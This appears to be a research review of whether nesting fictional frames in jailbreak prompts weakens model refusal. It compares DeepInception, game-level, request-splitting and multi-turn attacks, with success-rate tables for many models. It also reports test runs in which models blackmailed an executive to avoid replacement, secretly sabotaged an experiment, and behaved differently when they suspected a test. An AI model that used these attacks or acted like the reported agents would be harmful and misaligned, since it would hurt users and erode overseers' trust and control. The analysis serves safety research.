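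Some of this apparent loss of quality occurs because the model loses the request. Zhu and colleagues concluded from transcripts that the less capable models failed mainly at decoding the question, before they could reason about it. A multiple-choice score can't distinguish these failures, because a model that never recovered the question and a model that reasoned badly both give a wrong answer. With nested stories, a model has to find the request among the layers rather than decode it, so a small model might fail at a similar point.

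### The likelier cause on older models

The evidence suggests that small, older models such as Llama-2-7B lose the request and answer poorly, rather than start refusing again. Li and colleagues observed forgetting in nested stories, weaker models tend to lose more capability under complicated prompts, and ten nested tasks are hard for a model of that size to follow. I would not rate this explanation much higher than "more likely than not", because BAGEL's failures show that a smaller model can keep track of a request and still respond safely.

 

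There is less evidence for the strongest current models. Role-playing reduces their capability only slightly, so if ASR fell at the depths tested so far, forgetting would be a less plausible cause than it is on Llama-2, and refusal a more plausible one. DeepInception and the one-to-ten experiment each plot a single measure of harm against the number of layers, which doesn't separate refused requests from lost ones. Counts of fulfilled, refused and lost requests at each depth would show which explanation is right.

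## Scenes in sequence, split stories and long conversations

Several experiments add scenes, smaller requests or conversation turns without placing one frame inside another, and in most of them harmful responses become more common. If nesting is what weakens refusal, these additions should weaken it much less than extra layers do.

### Game levels

*SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2024) places one harmful request among harmless tasks in a single prompt. In one version, the tasks are levels of a game that the model plays in order. The game is the only fictional frame, so the nesting depth stays at 1. The judge model received only the part of the response that dealt with the harmful request, so longer games didn't give it more text to search.

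| Number of levels | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on Llama-3-8B | 57% | 58% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| ASR on Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 88% | 94% | 91% | 94% |

The test set has 100 requests, so the overall rise on each model is too large to be chance. Gemma-2's dip at six levels is a difference of three requests and is probably due to chance.

The team also moved the harmful request around within the game.

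| Position of the request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on Llama-3-8B | 2% | 59% | 59% | 80% | 75% | 74% |
| ASR on Gemma-2-2B | 76% | 88% | 86% | 91% | 98% | 90% |

Llama-3 almost always refused when the harmful request came first. This result is clearer than the paper's claim that the attack success rate (ASR) peaks at the fourth position. Only Llama-3 has that peak, and its last three positions are within six requests of each other.

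The position of the request could explain much of the effect of adding levels, because the paper's general procedure puts the request in the second half of the sequence, so it tends to come later in longer games. On Llama-3, ASR was 59% with the request in the second or third position, about the same as in games with three or four levels. It was 74% to 80% in later positions, about the same as in games with five to seven levels. The number of levels may therefore have had no effect of its own on this model. Gemma-2 fits this explanation less well, because its ASR was only 65% with three levels but at least 86% with the request in the second or third position. Keeping the request in second position and adding levels after it would separate the two effects. They are also hard to separate in nested stories.

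The wording of the story also has a large effect on ASR. Two other prompts from the same team each hide the request in a dialogue between characters, but on Llama-3 one had an ASR of 99% and the other 35%. That difference is three times as large as the one between three game levels and seven. An experimenter who writes a new story for each depth could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of depth.

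Saiem and colleagues also tried DeepInception's nested story once on each of the same requests. Its ASR was 8% on Llama-3 and 24% on Gemma-2, compared with 80% and 91% for the game. The size of the gap isn't very informative, because the team was comparing its own attack with someone else's and the prompts differ in many ways. But the game's success shows that a prompt doesn't need nested frames to be effective.

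### Splitting a request into smaller ones

In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) split requests for fiction into smaller requests over a conversation. When the model refuses one of these, their program splits it again, with the maximum set at one, two or three layers. A request for a bread recipe might be split into requests about the dough and the oven, and the dough request into requests about flour and yeast. These layers are levels in a tree of requests and don't place stories inside stories.

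The team tested 60 harmful questions on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-7B, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate rose with each additional layer allowed, though the values for each layer appear only in a chart. The main experiment used a three-layer version, and its average success rate across the models was 83.9%, compared with about 5% for direct requests.

The procedure almost guarantees that ASR rises with the number of layers. The program splits a request only after a failure and stops when it succeeds, so apart from random variation, a higher layer limit can only add to the earlier successes. Suppose one layer succeeds on 50% of questions and each further layer succeeds on 30% of those still unanswered. ASR would then go from 50% to 65% to about 76%. ASR would also rise if the gain came only from asking again. With nested prompts, by contrast, a five-frame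 prompt replaces the three-frame one and does not keep its successes, so ASR can fall.

More splitting also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, because the program checks every reply. On 96 dialogues the team had labelled by hand, GPT-4 was right 91% of the time and caught 99% of the real successes, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. If 5% of harmless replies were wrongly flagged, a dozen independent harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm about 46% of the time.

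Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge affect the success of attacks that unfold over a conversation. One attack, Chain of Attack, had an ASR of 81% on GPT-5 when it could send up to 50 messages. Its ASR fell to 46% with at most ten messages and no restarts, and to 21% when the team kept the larger allowance but required three judges to agree. Another attack, Crescendo, was almost unaffected by the limit on messages (24% and 25%), so no single correction would work for every method.

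### Conversations of up to 51 replies

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied user persistence without any fictional frame. They told one copy of a model to act as a persistent user with a harmful goal, involving either medical advice or weapons, while another copy answered as the assistant. Their "depth" counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

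| Model and goal | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, which is roughly the second reply. It fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first five steps from one reply to the next, and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. The paper also plots a single Llama run in which about 45% of sixth replies were safe, close to the ten-run average of 43%.

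The shorter conversations branch at each turn, where the model writes two alternative messages, so there are 2,048 paths by the sixth reply. The team repeated this ten times for each model and goal, so each figure for the first reply comes from only about 20 replies, but the later falls are far too large to be explained by that small sample. For the longer conversations, the team followed 2,500 unbranched paths per model and goal.

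Salmani and Lewis kept the opening request, the roles and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, fixed. They used the same model for both sides, so the user was never more capable than the assistant. They also checked whether the user was simply becoming more aggressive. The classifier rated more of the user's messages safe as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that earlier messages and concessions, and not only the latest message, may affect the assistant's replies.

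They don't claim that accumulated context is the sole cause. A mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal, so a message that the classifier rates as safe may put pressure on the assistant. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the number of turns, the user's earlier messages and the assistant's earlier replies, which all grow together. The classifier might also judge a reply more harshly after a long hostile conversation.

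### The same scenario in one message or several

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns. They gave ten models an invented situation, either in one message or spread over three, four or five turns. The user describes the situation as real, so it isn't a story and the nesting depth is 0. These four models show how much the results varied.

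| Model | One message | Three turns | Four turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 20% | 52% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 24% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 88% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama3-8B | 37% | 13% | 23% | 23% |

Nine of the ten models had a higher ASR with five turns than with one message, but ASR rose at every step in only two. Extra turns appeared to steadily weaken refusal in Llama3-70B but to strengthen it in Llama3-8B. Because models differ this much, the one-to-ten curve for nested tasks, which comes from a single model, may not hold for others.

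Even here, the longer versions differ in more than the number of turns. They add details or break up earlier messages, and the conversations include scripted replies in which the model is already cooperating. A model may continue to help because it appears to have helped so far.

The rate of harmful responses can also rise and then fall within a short conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in a total of 4,000 medical conversations, each with three user messages. It found that 26.4% of responses were unsafe after the first message, 63.0% after the second and 53.1% after the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second response, 495 had a safe third one. The messages differ in content as well as position, so the drop after the third message may not be a general effect of a third turn.

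| Study | What varied | Range | Models | How harmful responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Nested tasks | 1 to 10 | Llama-2-7B | Sharp rise to three, plateau, late decline |
| DeepInception | Nested scenes | 1 to 5 | Older models (2023–24) | Rise |
| Saiem and colleagues | Game levels | 3 to 7 | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B | Rise, mostly by five levels |
| Wang and colleagues | Layers of splitting | 1 to 3 | Eight, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Rise |
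| Salmani and Lewis | Assistant replies | 1 to 51 | Three open models | Fast rise, then a slower one |
| Jiang and colleagues | Conversation turns | 1 to 5 | Ten models | Usually higher by five turns, but uneven |
| *TAF-MED* | User messages | 1 to 3 | Eight models | Rise, then partial decline |

### Length and content

In nearly all of these experiments, adding layers also makes the prompt or conversation longer, and length alone can change how a model responds. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama and Qwen models with example questions and answers before making a harmful request. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models even meaningless filler worked. When the prompt also told the model to play a secret role, ASR typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near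 the maximum of 128,000. So ASR can rise and then fall without any added frames. But when the context was filled with ordinary prose instead of examples, the early peak usually came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is longer than many nested prompts.

Length doesn't always weaken refusal either. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to 40% according to its results section. These prompts are far longer than a typical nested story, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred extra words. Padding with unrelated fiction reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random text did. A padded control story should therefore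 use real prose, because gibberish may make the task harder in a way that extra scenes would not.

The content of the added text also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models moved from their usual assistant persona in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models, comparing each model's behavior after a long coding session with its behavior after filler material. The filler serves as a control, much like the padded single-layer story. Neither study measured refusal.

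### What this means for nesting

We would expect an early rise in harmful responses if nesting weakens refusal, but also if refusal weakens whenever a harmful request becomes a smaller and later part of a busy prompt. Experiments without nesting can therefore make the rise much weaker evidence that nesting matters. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone starts at even odds that nesting matters, and gives the rise a 90% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the rise would make them 82% confident that nesting matters. If the experiments without nesting then persuade them that the rise had a 70% chance even without an effect of nesting, their confidence should be only 56%.

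Nesting might still have an effect of its own. Suppose a three-layer story raises the attack success rate from 10% to 45%, and a matched single-layer story raises it to 35%. Nesting would then account for 10 points of the three-layer story's 35-point increase.

The late decline on Llama-2 may not be specific to nesting, since Kim and colleagues found a decline just by making the prompt longer. Harmful responses were still at or near their highest with seven game levels and after 51 replies, which is some evidence that the decline does depend on nesting, but the game stopped at seven levels and may have ended too early to show one.

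## Values during and after a nested story

Attack success rates are a poor measure of value adherence, which is how closely a model's judgements and choices match the values it shows outside the fiction. This is because a model can refuse nothing and still keep its values, or can start to judge right and wrong differently when nobody has asked for anything it should refuse.

A user might ask for a story about a baker who bulks out his flour with sawdust. A good version would give the baker excuses, such as that every shop does it and nobody can taste the difference. In writing them, the model has written a defence of fraud, but its own values are intact if it tells the user afterwards that the baker was wrong. The user might then ask for advice about a real shop that does the same thing, which the model has no reason to refuse. If its advice is more forgiving than it would have been without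 the story, the story has changed its judgement without changing its refusal rate.

A character's words are therefore weak evidence about the model's values. An answer to the user outside the story is better evidence, and so is an action with real effects, such as an email the model sends while playing a role. Nesting makes it harder to tell whose view an answer expresses. If a novelist at depth 1 condemns the baker at depth 2, the verdict might be the model's own or just what that novelist would think.

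### Direct requests after the story

DeepInception, which compared stories of one to five layers, also tested how models respond after the story ends. Li and colleagues followed a five-layer story with new harmful requests that had no fictional frame. They ran the same test after PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The scores below show average harmfulness, where a complete refusal scores 20%.

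| Model | Nested story | With 2 direct requests | With 5 direct requests | PAIR | PAIR with 5 direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 69.6% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 26.0% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 71.2% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2 | 42.8% | 27.6% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the later requests drew out more harmful content than the story had. But in their figures, the score rose only for Falcon, by about 4 points with five requests. It fell by 13 to 26 points for the other four models. The size of Falcon's rise is uncertain because another table in the paper gives its starting score as 37.6%.

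The story could still have a lasting effect even though the score fell after it ended. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with direct requests that follow no story, which this test didn't include. In a separate experiment on Llama-2, direct requests scored 20%, so 28.6% looks like a small after-effect.

It may well not be one, because the averages seem to include the story itself. Take GPT-4 with two direct requests. If the story scored 41.6% and the model completely refused both requests, the average of the three would be

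(41.6 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3 = 27.2%

which is exactly the reported figure. The same calculation gives 27.6% for Llama-2 and 31.9% for GPT-3.5, and these match too. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, although only the original responses could confirm the explanation.

If it is right, we can remove the first attack from the five-request averages and see how the direct requests scored alone.

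| Model | Direct requests after a nested story | Direct requests after PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 74% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-2 | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26% | No usable figure |
| GPT-4 | 26% | No usable figure |

The choice of attack made almost no difference. PAIR had barely worked on Falcon and had failed on Llama-2, so those conversations contained little harmful content that could influence later answers. The simplest explanation is that the direct requests would have received about the same scores without an earlier attack. Vicuna's 40% fits this. Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% for direct requests to Vicuna. If each success scored 5 out of 5 and every other response scored 1, the average would be 39%.

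The zeros for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are below the minimum possible score of 20%, so they may stand for missing results. Llama-2's score of 19.6% with two direct requests after PAIR is also below the minimum, so the comparison with PAIR contains at least some errors.

By contrast, GPT-4's score on another set of requests rose from 24% to 53% when Li and colleagues added three follow-up questions that continued the story and related to the original request. This suggests that the nested story weakened refusal in these older models mainly while the conversation stayed on the same subject. A cleaner test would send the same direct requests after a harmful nested story, after a harmless one of equal depth and length, and after no story.

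### Moral judgement after dark stories

Even if a model refuses direct requests as usual after a story, its moral judgement may have changed. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models distressing narratives and then asked them moral questions. Of the 300 narratives, 100 were extreme accounts of homicide adapted from real cases, and 200 described more everyday wrongs such as deception or invasion of privacy. The questions came from the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Each question presents two short scenarios and asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in the first, the second, both or neither, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

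After the homicide narratives, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.2% and Mistral-7B's from 52.7% to 38.7%, while Nemotron-49B's barely changed. Yu and colleagues report average drops of 12% to 31%. These are probably relative drops, since GPT-4.1-mini lost 11 percentage points, or 18% of its original accuracy. Errors increased most on ambiguous cases and on questions about vulnerable people.

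A model can lose accuracy either by becoming more tolerant of wrongdoing or by starting to condemn harmless acts. Yu and colleagues place Mistral-7B among the models that became too strict, and the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 among those that became more lenient. Nemotron-49B's judgements shifted in both directions, which could leave its accuracy almost unchanged. This classification deserves some caution because it includes two Qwen models missing from the paper's list of the ten models.

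A few models became slightly more accurate in some conditions, which the team interprets as instability rather than improvement. That may be correct, but if gains and losses both count as interference, accuracy alone can't be evidence against the hypothesis.

In the main control, the models answered the same questions without any narrative, with their randomness set as low as possible. The paper describes no neutral or cheerful story for comparison, so the effect of dark content is hard to separate from the effect of reading any story first. Kim and colleagues weakened refusal in Llama models with meaningless filler, so length alone plausibly caused at least some of the drop.

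The stories' content probably matters as well as their length. Stories about the neglect of vulnerable people lowered accuracy on questions about vulnerable people more than homicide stories did. Length alone could explain this only if the two kinds of story differed a lot in length.

First-person narratives had up to 18% more effect than third-person versions of the same events, which Yu and colleagues attribute to immersion. But the exam's scenarios also use "I", so a model might instead carry the murderer's guilt over to the next narrator. Rewriting the exam questions in the third person would test this.

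The team also looked for changes in practical advice. Without the narratives, a model advised a bullied student to talk to someone they trusted. After narratives about bullying and abandonment, it advised the student to stop hoping for help and become emotionally detached. Neither answer is a refusal, and a scorer that checks for prohibited content would probably pass both. The paper presents these answers as examples and doesn't report how often advice changed.

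The study varies theme, point of view and tone (homicide versus more everyday wrongs). It doesn't vary length or nesting depth, although Yu and colleagues attribute the effect to prolonged exposure.

### When a model suspects a simulation

A model sometimes adds a frame itself by concluding that an apparently real situation is a test. Even this single frame can push its behaviour in the opposite direction from a jailbreak story.

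In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), researchers made Claude Opus 4 the email agent of an invented company. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told it to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and ran the scenario 500 times. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the 107 runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. In the remaining runs, it didn't commit to either.

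The gap is far too large to be chance, but the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the belief, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both its conclusion and its action. For example, a model already leaning towards blackmail might be more inclined to treat the threat as real. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Asking the question may also have had an effect. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs in one version of the replacement scenario and 96% in another, well above even the 55.1%.

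A story and a suspected test both imply that nobody will get hurt. A story can make a model behave worse, but a suspected test can make it behave better because it also implies that someone is checking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction. A model with simulation awareness thinks its surroundings aren't real, and may take harmful actions that it would otherwise avoid. A model with evaluation awareness recognises a test of its alignment, and may behave better than usual. A test would therefore overestimate harmful behaviour in deployment in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

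These beliefs are often unstable. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. The models often said in one part of a run that a service was real and in another part that it was simulated, which makes it difficult to sort runs by belief.

Results from 2026 are less clear-cut than the blackmail figures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the models had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These results show no sign of a gap like the one for Opus 4, but groups this small could hide a substantial effect in either direction.

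In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous-task episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models differed in the same direction, but the paper reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a simulation and considered that refusing might be correct, but it poured after reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done". A model that suspects a test may comply because it guesses that the tester wants compliance.

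The best causal evidence comes from changing the model's internal state. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. In this design, researchers assign runs to groups rather than the model sorting itself into them, but suppressing a representation can have side effects. The increase is much smaller than the gap on Opus 4, so we shouldn't expect the same effect size on every model.

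Telling models what to believe doesn't work well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in deployment still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation. Without that instruction, the probability was about the same or higher. So an experimenter can't assume that a model accepts the frame in its prompt, whether that frame is "this is real" or "this is a story".

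A current model might suspect a test more often at depth 10 than at depth 1, because a ten-layer story is an odd prompt. If so, refusal could recover at high depth because the model recognises an evaluation, and the recovery might not carry over to ordinary use. I don't know how likely this is, but asking models at each depth whether they suspect a test would be an easy first check.

### Moral judgement at more than one depth

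None of these studies measures value adherence at more than one nesting depth, though such a study may exist. Li and colleagues varied depth but scored harmful content, and they made direct requests only after five-layer stories. Yu and colleagues measured moral judgement but didn't vary nesting. The Llama-2 ASR curve doesn't show whether value adherence changes with depth, because a model might write more harmful content at depth 3 and still judge it exactly as it would at depth 0.

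An experiment could place the same dishonest baker at depths 1, 3 and 5, in stories of equal length. After each story, the experimenter would leave the fiction and ask the model whether the baker did wrong, along with unrelated moral questions. Asking the same questions before any story would provide a baseline. The experimenter should count lenient and strict errors separately, since they could cancel out in an average. A factual question about what the baker put in the flour would help identify models that had merely lost track of the story.

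## The same nested prompt across model families

The same nested prompt can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on one model and 100% on another. Studies that compare models this way use a single fixed depth, so they show which models a nested story works on but give much less information about how extra layers would affect each one.

### Seventeen models in *HAUNTATTACK*

Ma and colleagues used DeepInception's prompt as a baseline in *HAUNTATTACK*, which is mainly about a different attack. They applied it to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, on six general models and eleven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The version of the prompt printed in the paper asks for five layers. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge model, with the cut-off of 6 out of 10.

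| Developer | Reasoning models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 93.4%, R1-Distill-Llama-8B 91.6%, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 89.8%, R1 81.7% | V3 83.5% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B 76.8%, Qwen3-8B 61.3%, Qwen3-32B 54.1% | Qwen2.5-7B 63.6%, Qwen2.5-3B 63.5%, Qwen-Max 43.5% |
| Meta | None tested | Llama-3.1-8B 41.6% |
| xAI | Grok 3 32.1% | None tested |
| OpenAI | o1-pro 31.0%, o3-mini 1.0% | GPT-4o 35.6% |
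| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.4% | None tested |

The three "distill" models are small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. With 520 requests, an ASR near 30% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so Grok 3, o1-pro and GPT-4o are roughly tied. To save money, the team did only one run of each model it accessed over the internet. DeepSeek-V3 also judged its own responses, which could have biased its ASR in either direction.

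Ma and colleagues say that many older attacks work less well on recent reasoning models, but that this one remains "consistently effective". In their tests, that was true of open-weight reasoning models from two developers, but the prompt was much less effective on the others. The average across all eleven reasoning models was 57.7%, with individual figures from 1.0% to 93.4%. The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 78.4%, and the four proprietary ones averaged 21.6%. The overall average also depends on the choice of models. Four of the eleven are R1 and its distilled versions, and if each developer counted once, the average would be about 45%.

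Some of the gap between open and proprietary models may come from filters outside the model. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found lower attack success rates on proprietary models. After analysing the samples, they attributed this to content moderation systems that some attacks triggered. A developer could add or remove such a filter without changing the model.

Ma and colleagues argue that the prompt works because a nested story is effectively a multi-step reasoning task, which engages models that are good at reasoning. If this were the main cause, we would expect reasoning models to be clearly more vulnerable than general ones. Reasoning models have an average ASR of 57.7%, compared with 55.2% for general models, and R1's ASR is slightly below V3's. Among R1 and its three distilled versions, R1 scores highest on all three mathematics and science benchmarks the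 paper reports, followed by the Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-1.5B versions. Their ASRs for the nested prompt are in the opposite order. Four related models are too few to show that reasoning protects against nesting, but they don't support the idea that it makes models more vulnerable. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in a single model test this more directly.

### One architecture at 0%, 42% and 92%

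A model's architecture is the arrangement of its processing layers and connections, and training sets the numerical weights within it. Ma and colleagues tested three models that shared the Llama-3.1-8B architecture but were trained differently.

| Model | Training | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's instruction and safety training | 41.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek's training on R1's outputs | 91.6% |
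| RealSafe-R1-8B | The distilled model with further safety training | 0.0% |

Researchers at Tsinghua University made RealSafe-R1-8B by training the distilled model further on examples of how to respond to harmful requests and jailbreaks. The nested prompt failed on all 520 requests, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. The size and architecture hadn't changed, so neither made the distilled model vulnerable. Architecture could still matter in other ways, such as by limiting how many layers a model can keep track of.

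Ma and colleagues say that the safety training did not include the nested prompt, which would mean the model did not simply memorise it. However, one of the training sets, JailbreakV, is a collection of jailbreaks, so the model may have seen similar role-play prompts. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the model can recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar story, though learning from similar prompts is still more useful than memorising a single one.

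The model may also have learned to refuse nested stories in general. Ma and colleagues report no test with harmless ones, so an ASR of 0% could mean either that the model spots the harmful request or that it refuses any nested story. Safety training removed the model's weakness to this nested prompt, but the model was still vulnerable to a different kind of attack in the same paper.

### Newer models

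In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 37 attacks, including DeepInception, on 20 more recent models. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, another common test set. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

| ASR for DeepInception | Models |
|---|---|
| 0% to 4% | Claude Haiku 4.5 (0%), MiniMax-M2 (0%), Hunyuan-A13B (1.5%), Qwen3-Max (2%), Gemini 3 Pro (3.5%) |
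| 15% to 44% | GPT-5.2 (15.5%), GPT-5.1 (19%), GLM-4.6 (22%), Qwen3-235B (29%), Grok 4.1 Fast (37.5%), Qwen3-Next-80B (44%) |
| 82% to 100% | Doubao Seed-1.6 (82%), Llama 4 Maverick (82.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (84%), Llama 4 Scout (94.5%), Kimi K2 (97%), ERNIE 4.5 (97%), DeepSeek-R1 (99%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (99.5%), Mistral Large 3 (100%) |

The average attack success rate is about 50%, but no model has a rate between 44% and 82%. The prompt is more than two years old and still worked nearly every time on several capable models, so improvements in general ability have not been enough to stop it.

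Results also vary a lot within some families. Google's models are at 84% and 3.5%, and Alibaba's three range from 2% to 44%. DeepSeek's and Meta's models are more alike, though there are only two of each. The developer is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond, unless its models had similar safety training.

Several models that resisted the nested prompt were vulnerable to other attacks. PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request, had an ASR of 90% on MiniMax-M2, 94% on Hunyuan-A13B and 74.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, at 13%, resisted both attacks well. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that current safety training fits fixed templates too closely and doesn't generalise to attacks that adapt. DeepInception's prompt has been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it. A model such as Hunyuan-A13B may instead have lost track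 of the request in the nested layers, because the scores don't distinguish that from a refusal.

A well-known jailbreak prompt can work less well than asking directly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three old prompts that tell the model to play a fixed character. These prompts use a single fictional frame, and the paper didn't test DeepInception. With five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, the plain requests had an ASR of 58% on Vicuna, and the three character prompts had 95% to 100%. On GPT-4o, the plain requests had an ASR of 7% and all three character prompts had 0%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the plain requests had 5% and the character prompts had at most 1%. Luo and Han think safety training against fixed personas probably explains the character prompts' low ASR on these two models.

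If newer models treat familiar fictional frames as a warning sign, adding layers could make them more likely to refuse. The attack success rate might then fall from the first layer onwards, instead of rising up to the third layer as it did on Llama-2. Nobody seems to have tested this with nested stories.

### Rankings that change between studies

Chen and colleagues tested the nested prompt on 14 models with 342 harmful requests. Its attack success rate was 3% on o1, 14% on GPT-5, 27% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54% on Grok 3. Four of the 14 models also appear in *HAUNTATTACK*.

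| Model | Ma and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 40% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks about twice as vulnerable as Llama-3.1-8B in one study and equally vulnerable in the other. Its attack success rate (ASR) in *OpenRT* is 99%. The studies therefore disagree about the ranking of the models as well as the overall ASR level. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest ASR of the four models in both studies, so the rankings aren't arbitrary.

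The choice of judge probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used 19 methods to score Vicuna's responses to attacks. For the nested prompt, the attack success rate was 2% with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, and 96% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The average across the 19 methods was 68%, the same figure they give for Vicuna in their comparison of models. The averages for several other attacks also match that comparison, so the figures for the other models are probably averages over many judges too.

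Averaging the results of lenient and strict judging methods pulls scores towards the middle. If a model gave harmless answers to every request, and 3 of the 19 methods wrongly counted them all as harmful, its average ASR would be 16%. GPT-5's 14% might mean that it complied with one request in seven, or that it hardly ever complied and a few methods misjudged its answers. Averaging could also be why these figures, which run from 3% to 68%, cover a narrower range than those in *OpenRT*.

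Old results are difficult to reproduce on new models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't always match the success rates in the original papers, and suggests that older models may have been more susceptible to older attacks.

A search in October 2026 found no tests of nested stories on models released since the spring. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of prompts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a family of fixed prompt transformations had success rates near zero on both models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those with an attack success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Large differences between developers have persisted. A nested prompt from 2023 would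 probably fail on the most resistant models, though one written for those models might do better.

### Adversarial Tales needed only one layer

A single fictional layer can be enough to get unsafe responses from recent models. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) put harmful material in 40 short single-layer stories and sent each one to 26 models from nine providers in one message with no follow-up. Three judge models voted on whether each response was unsafe, and people checked a 5% sample. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 71.3%.

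| Provider | Models | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2 | 91.2% |
| Meta (Llama) | 2 | 91.2% |
| Google | 4 | 86.7% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 79.9% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 77.8% |
| xAI | 2 | 52.5% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 50.0% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 47.5% |

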